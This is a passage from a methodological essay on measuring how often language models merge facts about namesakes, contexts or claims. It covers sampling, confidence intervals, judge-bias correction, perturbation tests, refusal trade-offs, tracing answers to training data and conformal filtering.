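Jung and Gonen also noticed a behavior much like a false merge, but left it out of their scoring. When asked about the invented "deathinducing excitation", a model might explain the real "death-inducing signaling complex" without mentioning the switch. They call this silent substitution and note that a user is likely to overlook it. Counting such cases in their data would be an easy first test of step 3.

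Researchers could test the assumption directly on real people whose details are in a register or local archive. If they could check 500 of the 2,000 answers this way, they would expect about 30 leaks at a 6% leak rate. Finding 60 would mean that leaks were half as common for the invented people as for the real ones, and that the estimate should be doubled.

Protein research uses a similar check, called entrapment, to test whether an estimated error rate is right. *Accurate de novo sequencing of the modified proteome with OmniNovo* (2025) paired each real sequence with a false one, in some cases made by swapping two neighbouring amino acids. The search software had no labels to distinguish them. A test for namesakes could pair each obscure real person with an invented one who has the same profession and decade of birth but a different town. Comparing leaks within pairs would show whether being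 real makes a difference, and for which kinds of people.

The questions about the two groups also need to cover the same mix of attributes. Lu and colleagues tested 15 attributes and found that models answered much more readily for some than for others. They attribute this to how regular the relation is inside the model. For some attributes, such as a landmark's country, one simple formula maps almost any subject's vector to roughly the right answer's vector, so the model can produce a plausible country for an unfamiliar landmark. No such formula works well for a company's chief executive. Across four models, the correlation between a relation's regularity and the rate of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. If the questions about invented people were mostly about countries and those about real people were mostly about parents, the leak rates would not be comparable.

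### Checking a sample by hand

However the researchers estimate the rate, people should check some of the answers, and the result needs an interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails on small samples. For example, when a sample contains no false merges, the formula gives an interval of zero width. This happens in the hand checks of GPTKB 2.0 by Hu and colleagues, who found 2 false merges in 100 same-name joins, 9 in 100 joins of different names, and none in 100 links that their system had reused from earlier decisions. The table gives 95% intervals for these counts from the textbook formula and from the Wilson method, one of the alternatives the 2025 paper considers.

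| Errors in 100 | Textbook formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 9 | 3.4% to 14.6% | 4.8% to 16.2% |

If a sample of 100 cases contains no errors, the textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives an interval of zero width, and if it contains two, the interval includes negative error rates. For two errors in 100, the Wilson method gives a range of about 0.6% to 7%. Estimating a rate near 2% to within one percentage point either way would require checking about 750 cases.

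The same method gives 4.2% to 8.4% for the 30 leaks in 500 questions, so the estimate of 15% could range from about 11% to 21%. That range is too narrow if the 500 questions consist of five about each of 100 people, because a model that confuses a person with someone else once will probably do so again. If answers about the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 questions carry only as much information as 167 independent ones, and the range widens to about 8% to 27%.

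Researchers often have another model judge the answers instead. Its errors bias the count, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from medical screening. Applied to merges, it is

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of real merges that the judge flags and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. Researchers estimate both from answers that people have labelled.

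Suppose the judge flags 9% of answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected rate is (0.09 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 5.3%, so more than half the flags are false alarms. If the specificity were 91%, the corrected rate would be zero. Because merges are uncommon, nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the false-alarm rate, so people should use most of their labelling time on answers without a merge. With 200 labelled answers without a merge and 50 with one, the interval for the corrected rate runs from about 1% to 9%, however many answers the judge reads.

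A judge may also be better at spotting one model's merges than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one set of labelled answers to correct the scores of several models unless there is a good reason to. If two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

### Changing one detail

Record linkage uses birth years as evidence, and researchers can test whether a model does too by changing the year in a question. Suppose the judge was born in 1951 and the glaciologist in 1974. The question "Where did Anna Brandt, born in 1951, study?" should get a different answer when the year is changed to 1974. If the model names the same university both times, it has ignored the year, and one of the two answers must be wrong. If the year is changed to 1962, when neither was born, the model should decline to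 answer.

Zhang and colleagues ran related tests with times, places, gender and negation, using invented facts so that the models' prior knowledge would not interfere. Nobody has reported such a test for namesakes. A test for namesakes would need a control in which only an irrelevant word changes, because a model's answers vary even when the relevant details stay the same.

The wording of a question affects the results a great deal. Jung and Gonen found that six models treated an invented concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. A leak rate from a single phrasing is therefore not very informative. Researchers should fix a set of phrasings in advance, use all of them for both real and invented people, and report the range as well as the average.

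New questions can also show whether the model confuses a particular pair of people or whether the first answer was a one-off mistake. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) retests suspected model behaviours with new questions and compares the count with what would be expected by chance. If a model merges a typical name in 5% of answers, it has a 1.6% chance of doing so in 4 or more of 20 independent questions. Four merges would be good evidence that the model merges a single suspected name more often than is typical, but if 200 suspected names were tested, about three would reach four merges by chance.

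### Predicting merges for new names

Belin and Rubin fitted curves that turned a pair's match weight into an error rate. A model has no match weight, but researchers could build a score s from what two namesakes have in common, such as the exact spelling, profession, country, decade of birth and sex. They could then fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × s,

where p is the probability of a merge. If each shared detail adds one point and the fit gives a = −5 and b = 1, the model merges 1.8% of pairs with one shared detail, 12% of those with three and half of those with all five. The gap in fame could enter as a second term.

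The curve has to pass a test on names that were not used to fit it. For 200 new pairs with a score of three, it predicts 24 merges. If checkers find 50, the curve has failed, even if it fitted the original names perfectly. The test should include new professions and countries, since a curve fitted to American athletes may not hold for Austrian judges.

Researchers are likely to try dozens of properties before they settle on a score, and some will seem to matter by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, offer a safeguard that also uses decoys. They record properties of each test question, such as whether it needs several look-ups, and compare the error rates of questions with and without each property. They then shuffle the labels and see how large a difference still appears. Suppose 6 of 20 real properties show a difference of at least 10 points, and so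 do 30 of 1,000 shuffled ones. Chance alone would produce about 20 × 30/1,000 = 0.6 such differences among the 20 real properties, so about 10% of the six are probably false. Any property that passes must also show a difference on a separate set of questions.

In a test on Claude Haiku 4.5, the method confirmed that questions with a long chain of look-ups were harder. The model got 65% of them wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. But the method gives no guarantee and needs many decoys. At least one of 41 meaningless properties passed the first stage in 23% of simulations with 100 decoys, and in about 10% with 1,000.

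Small samples were a bigger problem. With 150 or 160 questions, the method detected a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and the difference had to be about 36 points for an 80% chance of detection. A study of namesakes would need far more questions to find out whether a shared profession raises the false-merge rate from 5% to 10%.

### Refusals and false splits

A model that refuses every question makes no false merges, so the false-merge rate means little without the number of refusals. The table compares two hypothetical models on the same 2,000 questions about real people.

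| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes given | 800 | 100 |
| Correct | 600 | 90 |
| False merges | 120 | 5 |
| Other errors | 80 | 5 |
| False merges per attribute given | 15% | 5% |
| Questions answered correctly | 30% | 4.5% |

Model B has a third of Model A's false-merge rate, but it is useless for most questions. The models Jung and Gonen tested showed a similar pattern. Those that most often declined to discuss invented concepts also tended to decline to discuss common real ones more often.

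Refusals also need checking, because Jung and Gonen found false information in 17% of the 64 they read. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", one model wrote that this was not a widely known incident, then described a made-up collision at Los Angeles airport. Similarly, a model could decline to discuss the beekeeper Anna Brandt but still describe her as a judge in Graz.

To find false splits, researchers can ask the same question about one person under two descriptions. If the judge also wrote a well-known book on water law, they could ask for the birthplace of "the judge Anna Brandt" and of "Anna Brandt, who wrote the book on water law". If the model answers only the first question correctly, it may not have connected the two descriptions. Alternatively, it may never have learned about the book, so the researchers should first ask it who wrote the book.

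### Merged contexts and claims

The same idea works for contexts if researchers invent a context instead of a person. They could write a leaflet for a made-up drug that gives doses for adults and children but doesn't mention patients on dialysis, then put it in the prompt and ask for the dialysis dose. The model should answer that the leaflet doesn't give one. If it states that the leaflet gives the adult dose for dialysis patients, it has moved that dose into another context. If it suggests that the adult dose might apply and says this is a guess, that would not count as a false merge.

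To test for false merges of claims, researchers could write two short reports of invented studies, one linking evening coffee to short sleep and the other linking short sleep to high blood pressure. They would then ask the model what the studies found about coffee and blood pressure. The correct answer is that neither study measured this, and an answer that reports a link between the two is a false merge. Researchers could then add a report of a third study that did measure both, to test whether the model can distinguish a finding stated in one report from one assembled from several.

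In both tests, the researchers wrote every document, so they know which statements are merges and can calculate the rate directly. The tests can't measure how often real leaflets and studies leave such gaps. Applying the rate to ordinary use would again need a sample of real questions and an assumption that the two groups behave alike.

### Tracing answers to training text

When researchers invent the namesakes, they already know which one a leaked fact belongs to. For a wrong answer about a real person, they would have to look for the source, and for a few models they can search the training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developers have published all their training data. Within seconds, the tool highlights passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training text and links to the documents that contain them.

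The tool looks up the longest match that begins at each word and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. The matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", which clearly concerns her, and "performing at a young age and gained", which would fit thousands of musicians. In a biography that merges two people, only the first kind of match could show that two sentences come from documents about different people.

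False merges are also hard to trace with word-for-word search, because the model has attached a fact to a different name or description. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness in program code. When researchers renamed the variables, the word-for-word search tool OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets. On longer ones, the new names broke the text into fragments that many documents shared, and OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. Exact namesakes would cause less trouble because the name stays the same, but the search could still miss reworded facts.

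Even a perfect match shows only that the model could have learned the words from that document, not that it did. Tracing is therefore most useful for sorting errors by hand after the other steps have found them.

### Can a filter limit false merges?

Some methods are designed to keep false claims in a model's answers below a chosen level. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes one that Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024. A program splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, researchers take answers whose claims people have checked and find, for each answer, the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim. With 99 answers and a target of 90%, they use the 90th lowest of these cutoffs. If new questions resemble those used to set the cutoff, at least 90% of the filtered answers will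 contain no false claim.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends the idea to answers from retrieved documents, with targets of 90% and 95%, though one run used only 60 questions. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) makes the model generate answers whose claims have high confidence instead of deleting claims afterwards, which left more useful answers. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the share of false claims in medical answers, a fraction of the same form as the false-match rate. That share is harder to control because a stricter cutoff can raise it. If an answer has nine true claims and one false one, deleting five of the true ones raises the false share from 10% to 20%.

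None of these guarantees covers false merges if the checkers judge each claim separately. Every sentence in the merged biography of Dick Hanley was true of one of the two men, so the filter could keep them all and still meet its target. The method in the 2025 paper requires the remaining claims to fit together, but it was designed for chains of reasoning, where each step must follow from earlier ones. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) adds that this method requires information about which claims depend on which, and that this information may not be available.

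Researchers could instead have the checkers mark a claim as false unless it is true of the person in the question. The filter would then count merges as errors. But if the model is as confident about merged claims as about correct ones, only a very high cutoff will remove the merged claims, and it will also delete many true ones.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If one question in ten involves a shared name, a filter could meet a 90% target even if every answer about a shared name contained a false merge. A separate cutoff for shared names would prevent this, but setting one would require checked answers about such names and a way to recognise when a user's question involves one.
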